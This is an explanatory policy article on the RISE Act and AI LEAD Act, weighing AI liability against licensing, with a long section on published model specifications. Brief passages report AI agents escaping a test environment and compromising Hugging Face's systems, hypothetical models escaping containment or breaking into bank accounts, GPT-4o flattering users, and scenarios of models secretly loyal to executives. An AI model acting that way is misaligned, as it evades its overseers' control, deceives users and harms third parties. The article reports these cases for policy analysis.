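# Federal AI liability bills as an alternative to licensing: the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

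## Licensing and lawsuits as two ways to make AI developers careful

The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act, which US senators introduced in 2025, would set rules for courts to decide when AI developers must pay for harm their systems cause. Neither bill would create an agency with the power to approve or refuse new AI models, although two senators, an AI safety group and the head of OpenAI had all proposed one in 2023 and 2024.

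### Permission before release, payment after harm

To make a company careful, a government can step in before anything goes wrong by setting safety standards, ordering tests or keeping the power to block a release. Licensing is the strictest version, requiring a developer to get government permission before it builds or releases a model. Under a rule of this kind, American drug makers cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial evidence and approved it.

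Civil liability requires companies to compensate people they harm, and victims enforce that duty by suing. Unlike licensing, it doesn't require anyone to inspect the product in advance. The company takes care because it expects to pay damages if it doesn't. In the classic case, a wheel made of defective wood collapsed on Donald MacPherson's Buick and injured him. Buick argued that it owed him nothing because he had bought the car from a dealer, but New York's highest court sided with MacPherson in 1916. A history of product liability in Lawfare treats the ruling as the start of an era in which manufacturers could owe damages for negligence to people who had no contract with them.

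In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) compared the two approaches for the most capable general-purpose models. They argued that because courts judge each accident after it happens, lawsuits don't require officials to predict which precautions next year's models will need, and that a company will find it harder to lobby dozens of courts than a single agency. But victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular model, cases can take years, and some harms are too large for any company to pay for. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, but they saw lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrived and a useful supplement afterwards.

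### The legal terms, with a toy car

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, said that parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car breaks and injures their child, and asked why AI should be any different (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

To win a negligence suit, the parents have to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a cheap strength test on the axle that any sensible toy company would have run, and that this failure caused the injury. If the maker ran every sensible test and the axle snapped anyway, the parents lose. Under strict liability, they could win even then. They would have to show that the car was defective and that the defect hurt the child, but the maker could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

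Product liability law holds makers responsible for harm from defective products. It is less strict than its reputation suggests. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a mix of standards, some strict and some closer to negligence, that varies considerably from state to state. Parents who challenge the axle's design, for example, often have to prove that the maker could have adopted a safer one (a "reasonable alternative design"), which makes the maker's choices relevant again.

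A safe harbor is protection from liability for those who meet stated conditions. For example, a legislature might bar lawsuits against a toy company over a broken axle if the company has published its test results. The parents of a child injured by the axle would then have no case. California legislators have considered something similar for AI. According to *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, their SB 813 would shield developers who comply with standards set by third parties.

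Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It matters because Americans mostly sue over injuries under state law. If Congress passed a toy-car statute that preempted state claims, parents in Ohio could lose the right to bring a lawsuit that an Ohio court would have heard before.

### What an injured person could already do

In mid-2025, someone harmed by an AI system could already sue under state tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, without a new statute. Tort law put everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to hurt other people or damage their property, and van der Merwe and colleagues saw AI developers as no exception. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. In another, a user tells a released model to make money, and it breaks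 into bank accounts. A court could plausibly hold the developer liable in both. There were also real cases. By June 2025, a federal judge had let a mother's suit against Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide go ahead, on claims that included negligence and product liability.

The outcome of such cases was much less clear. The few courts that had considered whether software is a product had mostly held that it is not, unless it came inside a physical object, so product liability might not apply to chatbots at all. If a criminal had used a model, its developer could argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected states to disagree on that question, as they have on whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

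Negligence law also protects people more fully against bodily injury and property damage than against economic or emotional injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Some state legislators wanted to go further and faster. A Rhode Island bill, one of more than 1,000 AI-related drafts then under consideration across the country, would have come close to strict liability for injuries to people who had never used the system. The commentary in AI Frontiers argued that Congress should therefore act, because judges and state lawmakers lacked the expertise and uniformity to set clear rules for products sold nationwide.

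### Licensing in the US debate, 2023 to 2025

At a Senate hearing in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025).

That September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, turned the idea into an outline for legislation. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from Blumenthal's office, presented it as the product of several hearings with industry and academic witnesses. Under the outline, as reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, they would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could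 audit them. The outline did not specify the grounds on which the body could reject an applicant.

Hawley and Blumenthal's outline also provided for lawsuits. It called for private rights of action, which would let victims themselves sue AI companies, and for clarifying that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

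In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy urged lawmakers to adopt both licensing and liability. The Washington group is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning mass deaths or comparable damage from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. In April 2024 it published a full model bill of its own. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in its *Release* (2024) that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully, so the government has to monitor them and be ready to intervene.

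The blogger thezvi read the draft section by section in *RTFB* and found that its licensing rules would require separate permits for a "high-concern" system's hardware, its training run, possession of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and deployment. A panel of three randomly chosen officials would score each application within 60 days. The draft also made developers strictly liable for harm, allowed punitive damages, and barred the defense that nobody had foreseen the model's misbehavior.

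Critics quickly raised objections to the bill that apply to licensing in general. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", the legal term for a government block on speech before publication. The blogger supported most of the design but was uneasy about the discretion it gave officials. They could weigh an applicant's reputation, which might let them shut out newcomers or people they disliked. A company could also spend heavily on a system without knowing whether it would get a permit.

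California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer to becoming law than any other proposal. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from the most advanced models. It applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to put safeguards in place and build in a way to shut the model down completely. They would also have faced liability if the model caused or materially enabled "critical harms" such as major cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction. But they would not have needed a permit to train or release a model. Wiener had rejected both a license requirement and automatic liability for damage because he wanted light-touch legislation.

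Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, considered that second omission the bill's main weakness. Under the May 2024 text, developers would pay only if they had failed to take precautions specified in the statute, though nobody knew which precautions would make such a system safe. Weil preferred strict liability, reasoning that companies would look for better safety methods if they had to pay for every harm, but would do only what the statute required if they paid just for missed steps.

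Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported that the legislature passed the bill in August 2024 despite resistance from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. These objections had little to do with lawsuits. Newsom did agree with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The state bills that followed mostly moved from liability toward transparency, which Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

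In Washington, the change of mood had more to do with China and a new president. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a deliberate turn toward deregulation from the start of Donald Trump's second term, aimed at winning the AI race. Licensing also lost its best-known supporter in the industry. Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025 and warned that requiring companies to get government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasts this with his earlier description of a licensing agency as his "number one" recommendation. Executives from Microsoft and the chip maker AMD joined him in asking for a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

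The House passed a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That left an opening for bills that needed no new regulator, since courts already hear injury claims. A broader federal law remained out of reach. In September 2026, Altman told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that Congress had still not set up the "basic framework" he had expected after his first testimony. The White House considered government review of models before release in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, but the order that came out in June was voluntary, according to CSIS.

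### The two bills

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on June 12, 2025, while the moratorium was still before the Senate, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would create a safe harbor, making a developer immune from civil liability for certain errors its AI product makes while a physician, attorney or other licensed professional is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documentation and the instructions that shape the product's behavior, and warn professionals of its known limits. Developers would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or engaged in willful misconduct. Where the immunity applied, it would preempt claims under state law.

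Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development) on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would declare AI systems to be products, settling the question that had troubled state courts. It would let individuals, alone or in groups, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court over harm the systems cause. Some of the grounds for suing rest on negligence and one on strict liability. The act would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. One clause does set a condition on release, though it falls far short of a safety review. A foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its system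 there.

Durbin and Hawley present liability as the lighter way to govern. In their bill summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, they stress that the bill does not prescribe development steps and leaves companies free to innovate, so long as they answer for the results. Liability may not seem light to those who have to pay it. Wiener had treated automatic liability as too heavy for a light-touch bill, and Phillips-Robins and Singer name developer liability among the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Lummis started from the opposite complaint to Durbin and Hawley's. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), a statement from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, describes existing liability rules as a barrier to innovation, made worse by differences between the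 states.

Describing these bills as an alternative to licensing is therefore an interpretation that needs testing. It fits the RISE Act awkwardly, because Lummis set out to limit lawsuits that people could already bring, and her announcement did not mention licensing AI models. It fits the text of the AI LEAD Act better than it fits the views of Hawley, the bill's Republican sponsor. He asked for both licenses and lawsuits in 2023, and in 2025 he also backed a separate bill for mandatory federal testing of advanced models, so he may never have meant the lawsuits to replace other regulation.

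## How the RISE Act trades immunity from lawsuits for published documents

The RISE Act offers AI developers immunity from some lawsuits in return for publishing documents. A developer can instead keep its documents private, in which case injured people can sue it under state law as before.

### Who and what the immunity covers

U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) defines a developer as anyone who creates, trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under their own brand, even if another firm built the technology. If a medical company put its name on a scan-reading tool that runs on OpenAI's model, both companies would be developers. A hospital that retrained the tool on its own patients' scans might be one too. Each would apparently have to meet the bill's conditions itself, which could be awkward for the medical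 company because it may never have seen the instructions OpenAI used in training.

A learned professional is someone with specialized training who holds a license or similar authorization, owes clients a duty of care under professional standards, and exercises independent judgment when using tools such as AI. Lummis's examples are physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisors. The requirement of independent judgment may describe how such professions work in general, or it may mean that the professional must have used judgment in the case at hand. On the second reading, a developer would lose its immunity if a radiologist approved the AI's readings without looking at the scans.

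The RISE Act defines a client as someone who engages a professional, relies on their expertise, and has a relationship with them governed by professional rules. Patients seldom choose their radiologist, and many never meet them, so lawyers could argue over whether a patient "engages" a radiologist.

The immunity applies to "errors". An output, action, recommendation or material omission is an error if it is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A product's failure to do something it expressly or implicitly presents itself as able to do is also an error. Foreseeability usually helps the injured person in a negligence case, because a developer that could have foreseen the harm should have guarded against it. In the RISE Act, it helps define what the immunity covers, so the bill would block some of the suits that patients have the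 best chance of winning.

The immunity depends on how the product was being used, regardless of who was hurt. Suppose an engineer uses an AI product to check a bridge design for a city, the product misses a weak joint, and the bridge collapses, injuring a driver. The driver could not sue a developer that had met the bill's conditions, because the error happened while the engineer was serving a client, the city.

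### What the developer has to publish

Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification, and maintain both afterwards. The card describes the sources of the training data, how the developer tested the product and how well it performed, its intended uses and limits, and the safeguards against errors. The card must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. This sets no fixed minimum, so a thin card is enough if every company publishes thin cards, although one company with a much better card might raise the standard for the rest.

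The specification covers the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt, which the model receives before the user types anything, any other material hidden from the user, any "constitution" or similar guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. For a scan-reading product, raters following that guidance might penalize a false alarm more than a missed tumor, which a radiologist would want to know.

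The bill lets developers redact parts of the specification but has no such provision for the card. They may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and they must justify each redaction in writing when they make it. The bill names no official to review these justifications, so a judge would probably be the first to test one, after someone had been hurt and sued.

The developer also has to give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails, and the fields in which its use is appropriate. Because the requirement covers only known limitations, a developer that never tested its product on children's scans has no known failures on them to report. A careful reader might still notice that the tests left out children, because the model card has to explain how the developer ran them.

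### What ends the immunity

The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. Recklessness roughly means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. A developer that forgot to run a sensible test could therefore keep its immunity, but one that sold its product knowing it had failed the test probably could not.

The developer must also update the documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails. It loses its immunity only if it misses this deadline and the missing update also "proximately causes" a harm after the deadline. A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to an injury to make someone legally responsible for it. VentureBeat (2025) omits this second condition when it reports that a developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity.

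Because the developer must "continuously" maintain its documents to qualify for immunity, a patient's lawyer could argue that any out-of-date model card ends the immunity, whether or not it hurt anyone. A court would probably reject this, since it would make the proximate cause requirement pointless. The lawyer might do better to argue from the bill's reference to "a harm" that once a missed update has injured one patient, the developer loses its immunity for that product altogether, even against patients whose injuries had nothing to do with the update.

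A patient injured on day 20 could not rely on the missed deadline. They would have to argue that the developer was reckless to stay silent, or that it had failed to tell professionals about a fault it already knew about.

### Which lawsuits survive

The bill does not preempt state-law claims against the developer based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. Clients and patients can also still sue the professional, because the bill protects only developers. As VentureBeat pointed out, a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without checking it would still be liable to the client. The immunity has no exception for suits by professionals, so a doctor who had paid damages to a patient apparently could not sue the developer for a share of the money.

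Federal law already gives some makers of medical devices similar protection, but only after a strict government review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims over the safety of a device that had been through the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a device that the agency had only cleared as equivalent to an older one. Most AI medical devices have taken this easier route, so patients can still sue their makers. The RISE Act would let those makers gain immunity by publishing documents instead of going through full premarket approval. In that sense, the bill would offer them an alternative to licensing.

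### A missed tumor, four ways

Suppose a hospital buys an AI product that reads chest scans. The product marks a patient's scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a tumor visible on the scan grows for a year before anyone finds it. The developer had carelessly, but not recklessly, trained the product on too few tumors of that kind. Assume too that the radiologist and the patient fit the bill's definitions.

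The patient can sue the radiologist in every version of this scenario, but must prove that the radiologist fell short of what a competent colleague would have done. Relying on AI does not automatically excuse the radiologist. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their readings whether or not they use AI, and are among the doctors most often sued over missed or late diagnoses. If the radiologist is an employee and loses, the hospital may also have to pay.

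The developer is immune if it released both documents, kept them current and warned radiologists about the faults it knew of. The patient can then recover only from the radiologist and perhaps the hospital, and may get nothing if the radiologist was careful.

That outcome may not be rare. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults to imagine being jurors in the case of a cancer patient who got worse after a chemotherapy dose. When the AI system had recommended the standard dose, participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 if the doctor had followed the advice and 4.74 if not. When it had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers judged equivalent. These were survey ratings of a dosing decision, not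 verdicts about reading a scan. Still, if jurors feel the same way about a radiologist who agreed with the AI, the patient could lose the suit against the radiologist and have no one else to sue.

**An unjustified redaction.** Suppose the developer blacked out a line of the specification that told the product to report faint shadows as normal, to reduce false alarms. Because the line concerns safety, the developer could not withhold it even with a written explanation. The developer therefore has no immunity, and the patient does not need to show that the redaction contributed to the injury. But the patient still has to prove under state law that negligence or a defect caused the harm. In some states, a radiologist who pays damages may be able to recover part of them from the developer. The patient's lawyers would probably need a court order to see the blacked-out line.

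In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers in January that its product often misses tumors on images from one make of scanner. It should have updated its model card by February but still hasn't by April, when a hospital scans a patient on that make of scanner and the product misses a tumor. If the patient can prove that an updated model card would have led the hospital to stop using the product with those scanners, the developer loses its immunity and the patient can sue both the developer and the radiologist. The radiologist has a better defense because the developer gave no warning, and might also seek a contribution from the developer.

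This could be hard to prove. If the radiologist admits never reading model cards, and nobody else at the hospital read them either, the developer can argue that an update would have changed nothing. The bill therefore helps patients most when professionals read the documents.

**An outdated card that did not cause the harm.** This time the missing update concerned wrist fractures in children, but the patient is a 60-year-old with a lung tumor. On the most natural reading, the developer keeps its immunity, and the patient can recover only from the radiologist and perhaps the hospital, as if the card had been current. If a missed deadline alone ended the immunity, the patient could sue the developer too.

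### Should the professional carry the risk?

Senator Cynthia Lummis argues for the bill partly on the grounds that differing state rules create legal uncertainty. Her office said that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. She also argued that professionals should verify what AI tells them and stand behind their advice, as they would when using any other tool. She says the bill does not grant "blanket immunity", because developers have to disclose how their products work and professionals remain answerable to clients.

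Liability for the use of AI in medicine was uncertain. Two months before Lummis introduced the bill, Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that there had been no notable malpractice suits over AI, so courts had had little chance to settle who was responsible. Even so, three in five physicians were using AI in 2024, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in the same article.

The bill would also leave much of the uncertainty in place. It would standardize only the conditions for immunity, although PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability In Certain Uses* (2025) described it as creating a single federal standard. State law would still govern malpractice and every claim against a developer that had not met the conditions.

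Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objected that the bill shifts too much of the risk onto professionals. His worry has some support among people who want more AI in medicine. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, warns that fear of liability can make doctors and hospitals reluctant to adopt AI. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, favors liability reform partly because malpractice suits often place excessive or misplaced liability on physicians. The RISE Act reduces the risk to AI developers instead. If doctors come to believe they alone will be liable for an AI product's mistakes, the bill could slow the adoption that Lummis wants to encourage.

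Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible when AI leads to a bad outcome. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. A court could not order the manufacturer to share responsibility where the RISE Act's immunity applied.

Felix Shipkevich, an attorney, defended the immunity by arguing that developers cannot control how people use their models downstream. This argument is persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot but much less so for a product sold to read chest scans, and the bill treats the two alike. The chatbot's developer doesn't know which lawyer will ask it about which case, or whether the lawyer will check the answer. The developer of the scan reader chose the use, picked the training data and ran the tests,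 while the radiologist cannot retrain the model or inspect most of what went into it.

### What lies outside the bill

The immunity applies only when a licensed professional uses the AI to serve a client. It would not affect the suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, because he was using a companion chatbot on his own. Nor would it affect a suit by someone who asked a chatbot about chest pain instead of seeing a doctor. PYMNTS noted that the bill also does not cover self-driving cars.

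The RISE Act's immunity would also usually not cover autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute have all disclosed serious failures to contain such agents (LawAI, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No doctor or attorney was using the agents to help a client, so the Act would not have protected OpenAI from a suit by Hugging Face. It also would not have required OpenAI to prevent the breach.

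This makes the bill's opening findings rather surprising. Congress would acknowledge that industry leaders are discussing superintelligence that could "fundamentally reshape" American society. It would also find that AI systems which may affect the future of human civilization need governance that balances innovation with transparency and responsibility. But the rest of the bill doesn't mention superintelligence or make special rules for the most powerful models. The published documents, which anyone could read, are the bill's connection to those concerns.

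### The moratorium on state AI laws

The ten-year moratorium that was before the Senate when Lummis introduced her bill would have restricted the states much more broadly. The House had passed it as part of a budget bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House version exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. Senator Ted Cruz's Senate version would instead have required states to comply to remain eligible for additional federal broadband funding, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

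People disagreed about whether the moratorium would have stopped injury suits. An unsigned memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, argued that it would have blocked even a wrongful death case over an AI misdiagnosis. The moratorium exempted general laws that treated AI like other systems with "comparable functions", but the memo objected that AI usually replaces a person, so there would often be no comparable system. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* read the exception more broadly and suggested that general laws could still apply to AI.

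If the memo was right, the moratorium would have undercut the RISE Act. Developers would already have been safe from most state lawsuits for ten years, so they would have had little reason to publish anything in return for immunity.

Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, but the compromise collapsed. Blackburn then offered the amendment that removed the moratorium from the budget bill on July 1. According to Axios (2025), some Republicans thought their own states' AI rules were valuable, and some objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. The RISE Act remained before the Senate with no co-sponsors, according to AIP's science legislation tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025).

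## What published model specifications reveal, and how safety advocates judged the trade

The model specification was the rarer of the two documents the RISE Act asks for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* checked eight leading developers in November 2025 and found no detailed specification from six, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. People worried about catastrophic risk liked the bill mainly because it asked for this document.

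### What each part could show an outsider

The system prompt is the easiest part to change and therefore to abuse, because a developer can edit it in minutes without retraining the model, and users never see it. In 2024, Google's Gemini drew Vikings, America's Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers as people of several races. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* traces this to an instruction in Gemini's prompt to specify different genders and ethnicities whenever it drew people, and not to reveal the guideline.

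A constitution works more slowly, through training. In the method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then learns from the rewrites. Next it compares pairs of answers against the same principles, and further training rewards the kind it rated higher. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business that built a product on the model, then the user's. A doctor could learn from this ranking whether a software vendor's instructions would override the doctor's own.

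A company's guidance to human raters shows what it rewards in practice, which may differ from what it says it wants. For example, a company might call for frank answers in its constitution but tell raters to give higher marks to answers that agree with the user. Someone would need both documents to notice the conflict.

Even all of this might not explain a model's behavior. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals, according to *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The RISE Act would require OpenAI to publish its instructions to the people who gave feedback, but probably not its formula for combining that feedback with other signals.

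### Why people worried about catastrophe want to read them

Outsiders could at least tell that the flattery was a mistake, because OpenAI had published how it intended its model to behave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had disagreed about California's SB 1047, but both argued for publication in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), partly for this reason. Users who knew the intended behavior could report departures from it, and researchers could study those reports to learn why training goes wrong. Kokotajlo and Ball also expected outside readers to catch problems in the documents, much as they catch bugs in open-source code. Their most important reason was the democratic one that people deserve to know what goals powerful AI systems are learning to follow.

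The remedy for a model's dangerous behavior depends on whether the developer intended that behavior. If a model helps someone build a weapon because its developer told it never to refuse a request, the public can demand a better instruction. If the model helps despite an instruction to refuse, the developer does not fully control its product, and a better-worded document may not help.

Outsiders had to work out for themselves what instructions xAI, Elon Musk's company, had given its chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users discovered that a change to the system prompt had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and reversed the change, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On May 14, Grok started talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in response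 to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The company then posted its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The wording of the May instruction comes from Grok's own output, which may be partly fabricated. Some people suspected the text had reached the model through a connected tool instead of the prompt. The RISE Act's definition of a specification would probably cover text delivered by either route.

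The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo leads policy work, is a nonprofit that forecasts the development of superhuman AI. It argued that nobody could make such a change to a public prompt without everyone knowing. This is true only if the published prompt is the one in use and someone checks it in time. Publication did not prevent the next incident, in July 2025, when another prompt change led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments, according to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework still described no measures against unauthorized changes to the prompt.

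The AI Futures Project worries more about a hidden agenda in a far more capable system. A company with a careful plan to manipulate public opinion would train the bias into the model, where it could be subtler than Grok's outbursts and leave no trace in the prompt. The group also runs war games about struggles for control of superintelligent AI. In some, the outcome depended on whether the specification told the AI to obey the chief executive even against its usual ethics, or to follow only lawful decisions made through normal company procedures. Publishing the specification beforehand would give people a chance to object.

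But a company that wanted its AI to be secretly loyal to the chief executive would be unlikely to say so in a public document. Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, warns that a model could follow its published specification perfectly and still have such loyalties. The AI Futures Project answers that companies are more reluctant to lie than to keep quiet, because regulators, investors and journalists punish lies more harshly. It also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers so that employees could report a second, secret specification. The RISE Act has no whistleblower provision, though it still allows fraud suits.

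### A tentative endorsement

Lummis's office consulted the AI Futures Project while drafting the bill, and Kokotajlo announced that the group "tentatively" endorsed it. VentureBeat reported in *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) that he welcomed the push toward transparency but had three reservations.

He thought the 30 days a developer has to update its documents could be too long in a crisis. Grok's outburst in May lasted only hours. It isn't clear whether an edited prompt counts as a "new version" under the bill. Even if it does, xAI could have restored the old prompt the same day and had nothing to correct by the deadline. A rival draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would instead require developers to update the specification before making material changes to a product's features or intended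 use.

Kokotajlo also expected companies to redact too much, citing intellectual property. He suggested making them explain how each redaction serves the public interest, whereas the bill would require them only to explain why the passage is a trade secret.

The bill is stricter than the AI Futures Project wanted in one respect, though. The group would let a company black out a list of especially dangerous bomb-making techniques that the model must never mention, for example, if the company explained why readers should trust the redaction. The RISE Act would not allow that, because the list concerns safety. The developer would have to publish the list, stop using it to instruct the model, or give up its immunity. Ball's draft would avoid this problem by allowing redactions for public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

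Kokotajlo's remaining worry was that a company could keep its specification secret and accept the lawsuits, which would limit transparency in the riskiest cases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, found the bill constructive but did not endorse it. It warned that model cards could mislead people if nobody outside the company audited them. ARI (2026) has since published a blueprint that calls for minimum federal standards for developers' safety plans and independent checks on whether the plans meet them. The blueprint would also give the government confidential access to information about models that companies use only internally. The RISE Act might not cover those models, because it requires developers to publish only before "deployment", which it does not define. Groups concerned with tech justice were more hostile, and the AI Now Institute's *Reject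 Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* urged lawmakers to vote the bill down.

By July 2026, the AI Futures Project was recommending far more openness than any specification could provide. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would make nearly all frontier AI research public, including code and experiments, but keep model weights secret. The group reasoned that governments now depend for technical advice on employees of the companies they want to regulate, who have a conflict of interest. It accepted that more new algorithmic advances would leak, roughly estimating 67% under its plan, compared with 14% under the most secretive arrangement it considered.

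### Which companies would take the deal?

To test Kokotajlo's worry about opting out, suppose a company expects to lose $20 million to lawsuits that the RISE Act's immunity would block, and that publishing its documents would cost it $5 million in staff time and help to competitors. With these invented figures, the company would publish because doing so would leave it $15 million better off.

If the documents would expose something worth $200 million to hide, publishing would leave the company $180 million worse off, so it would keep them private and pay for the lawsuits. Congress would have to raise the company's expected liability more than tenfold to make publishing worthwhile, but the RISE Act does not increase anyone's liability.

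The right to redact worsens this problem. If $190 million of a $200 million secret's value lies in an ordinary trade secret unrelated to safety, the company can redact that part. Publishing the rest costs it only $10 million, so it takes the immunity. But a company whose $200 million secret is an instruction to steer users toward its owner's political views would struggle to present that as a trade secret unrelated to safety. The companies that still refused to publish would therefore tend to be those whose secrets the public had most reason to see.

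The offer is also weak for companies that sell little to professionals. A maker of companion chatbots might expect lawsuits over professional use to cost it only $100,000, and would not spend $5 million to avoid them even if it had nothing to hide. Most of the harms that worry Kokotajlo would not add to the $20 million either, because the immunity would rarely cover damage by autonomous agents.

Customers might be able to pressure secretive companies more than the bill does. If hospitals refused to buy products without published specifications, a company could lose $300 million in sales by staying silent, and even the $200 million secret would no longer be worth keeping. The company might then be tempted to publish a false specification. If exposure would lose it $500 million, lying to gain only the $20 million of immunity would pay only if the chance of exposure were below 4%. Lying to gain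 the immunity and keep the sales, together worth $320 million, would pay at any chance below 64%. Customer pressure would therefore work much better alongside audits and whistleblower protection.

### How well specifications predict behavior

Even an honest specification is of limited use to a doctor or lawyer if the model doesn't follow it. OpenAI's own tests suggest that its models usually do, at least in easy cases. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports results from 596 short conversations, each designed around one clause of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

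Some of the improvement is to be expected, because OpenAI changed the specification after training the older models. Guo and Wolfe also used simple, everyday requests without tricks and left out tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

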